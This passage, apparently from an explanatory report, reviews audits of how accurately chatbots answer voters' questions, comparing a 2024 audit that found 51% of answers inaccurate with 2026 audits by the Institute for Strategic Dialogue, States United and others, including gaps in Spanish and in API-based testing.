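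In the last step, reporting, participants learned to turn their findings into recommendations that product teams, lawyers and executives could use. Weedon and colleagues warn that some of the harms they found did not match any risk companies already cared about. They also ask whether companies use red teaming to reduce risk or "just to check a box". They do not say how many prompts the testers tried or how often the models failed, so voters can learn from their examples that these failures can happen, but not how common they are.

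### Audits of voting answers

An audit can measure how often chatbots fail by putting the same questions to several models and grading every answer. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) brought together more than 40 election officials and other experts in January 2024. They distinguished their method from red teaming because the testers asked ordinary voters' questions and did not try to trick the models. The testers put 26 questions to five models, and a team's majority vote decided whether each of the 130 answers was accurate.

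They judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with about one in five answers wrong. All five models failed when asked how to register in Nevada. Four of them said registration closed weeks before the election, although Nevada lets people register on election day. Nevada's secretary of state, who took part, said that someone who relied on such an answer close to the election "would have never voted".

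Ten days before one of the audit's tests, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would direct voters to CanIVote.org, but none of GPT-4's answers mentioned the site. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the testers used an API, which developers use to build a model into their own products, rather than the ChatGPT website. Meta called the results "meaningless" for a similar reason, and Anthropic said its election pop-up would not appear through the API. Angwin and colleagues reply that many apps use these APIs, so voters may get the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

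In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online manipulation, tested six newer models in a larger audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). In the main test, the models answered 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. Analysts compared the answers with official information and found 29% of the English ones incomplete, outdated or wrong. Most of these were correct but left out something a voter needed. About 12% of all the English answers were outdated or wrong, including two in which Meta's model gave the wrong date for Election Day.

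The fall from 51% to 12% suggests that chatbots have improved a lot, but the two audits used different questions and grading rules, so comparing them can't show how much. Other 2026 results vary just as widely. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search early in the year, down from 8.2% and 6.9% the previous autumn. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error.

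Much of this gap may come from the questions. De la Fuente's team deliberately picked states with recent rule changes or disputes, and wrote more than half of the voting questions around local rules. States United mostly asked standard questions, and its second round covered only three states. States United also found that accurate answers could be unhelpful. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers, and usually left out some candidates for governor.

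The 2024 audit and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit both found that models handle famous conspiracy theories better than practical details. The only question that all five models answered accurately in 2024 was about claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. In 2026, none of the six models endorsed more than 4% of the misleading claims that testers gave them in English. Companies have an obvious reason to prepare for those claims, but giving voters a wrong deadline may stop more people from voting.

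The 2026 audit also supports Skeadas's concern about languages other than English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and all six models did worse in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but a gap this large across all six probably isn't.

The results for Sonnet 4.6 show why a company's own tests can't replace an audit. Anthropic reported that the model searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms. In the June audit, with web search available, only 64% of its English answers were accurate and complete. Both figures can be right, because a model can search the web and still miss an exception to a state's ID rule. Voters need correct answers, and the 95% figure doesn't measure how often the model gives them.

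The June audit has a similar gap. It tested five of the six models through APIs, which may leave out the banners and other safeguards that voters see. It also took place four months before OpenAI announced that official voting data was live in ChatGPT, so it could not test the version that Americans used just before they voted in November.
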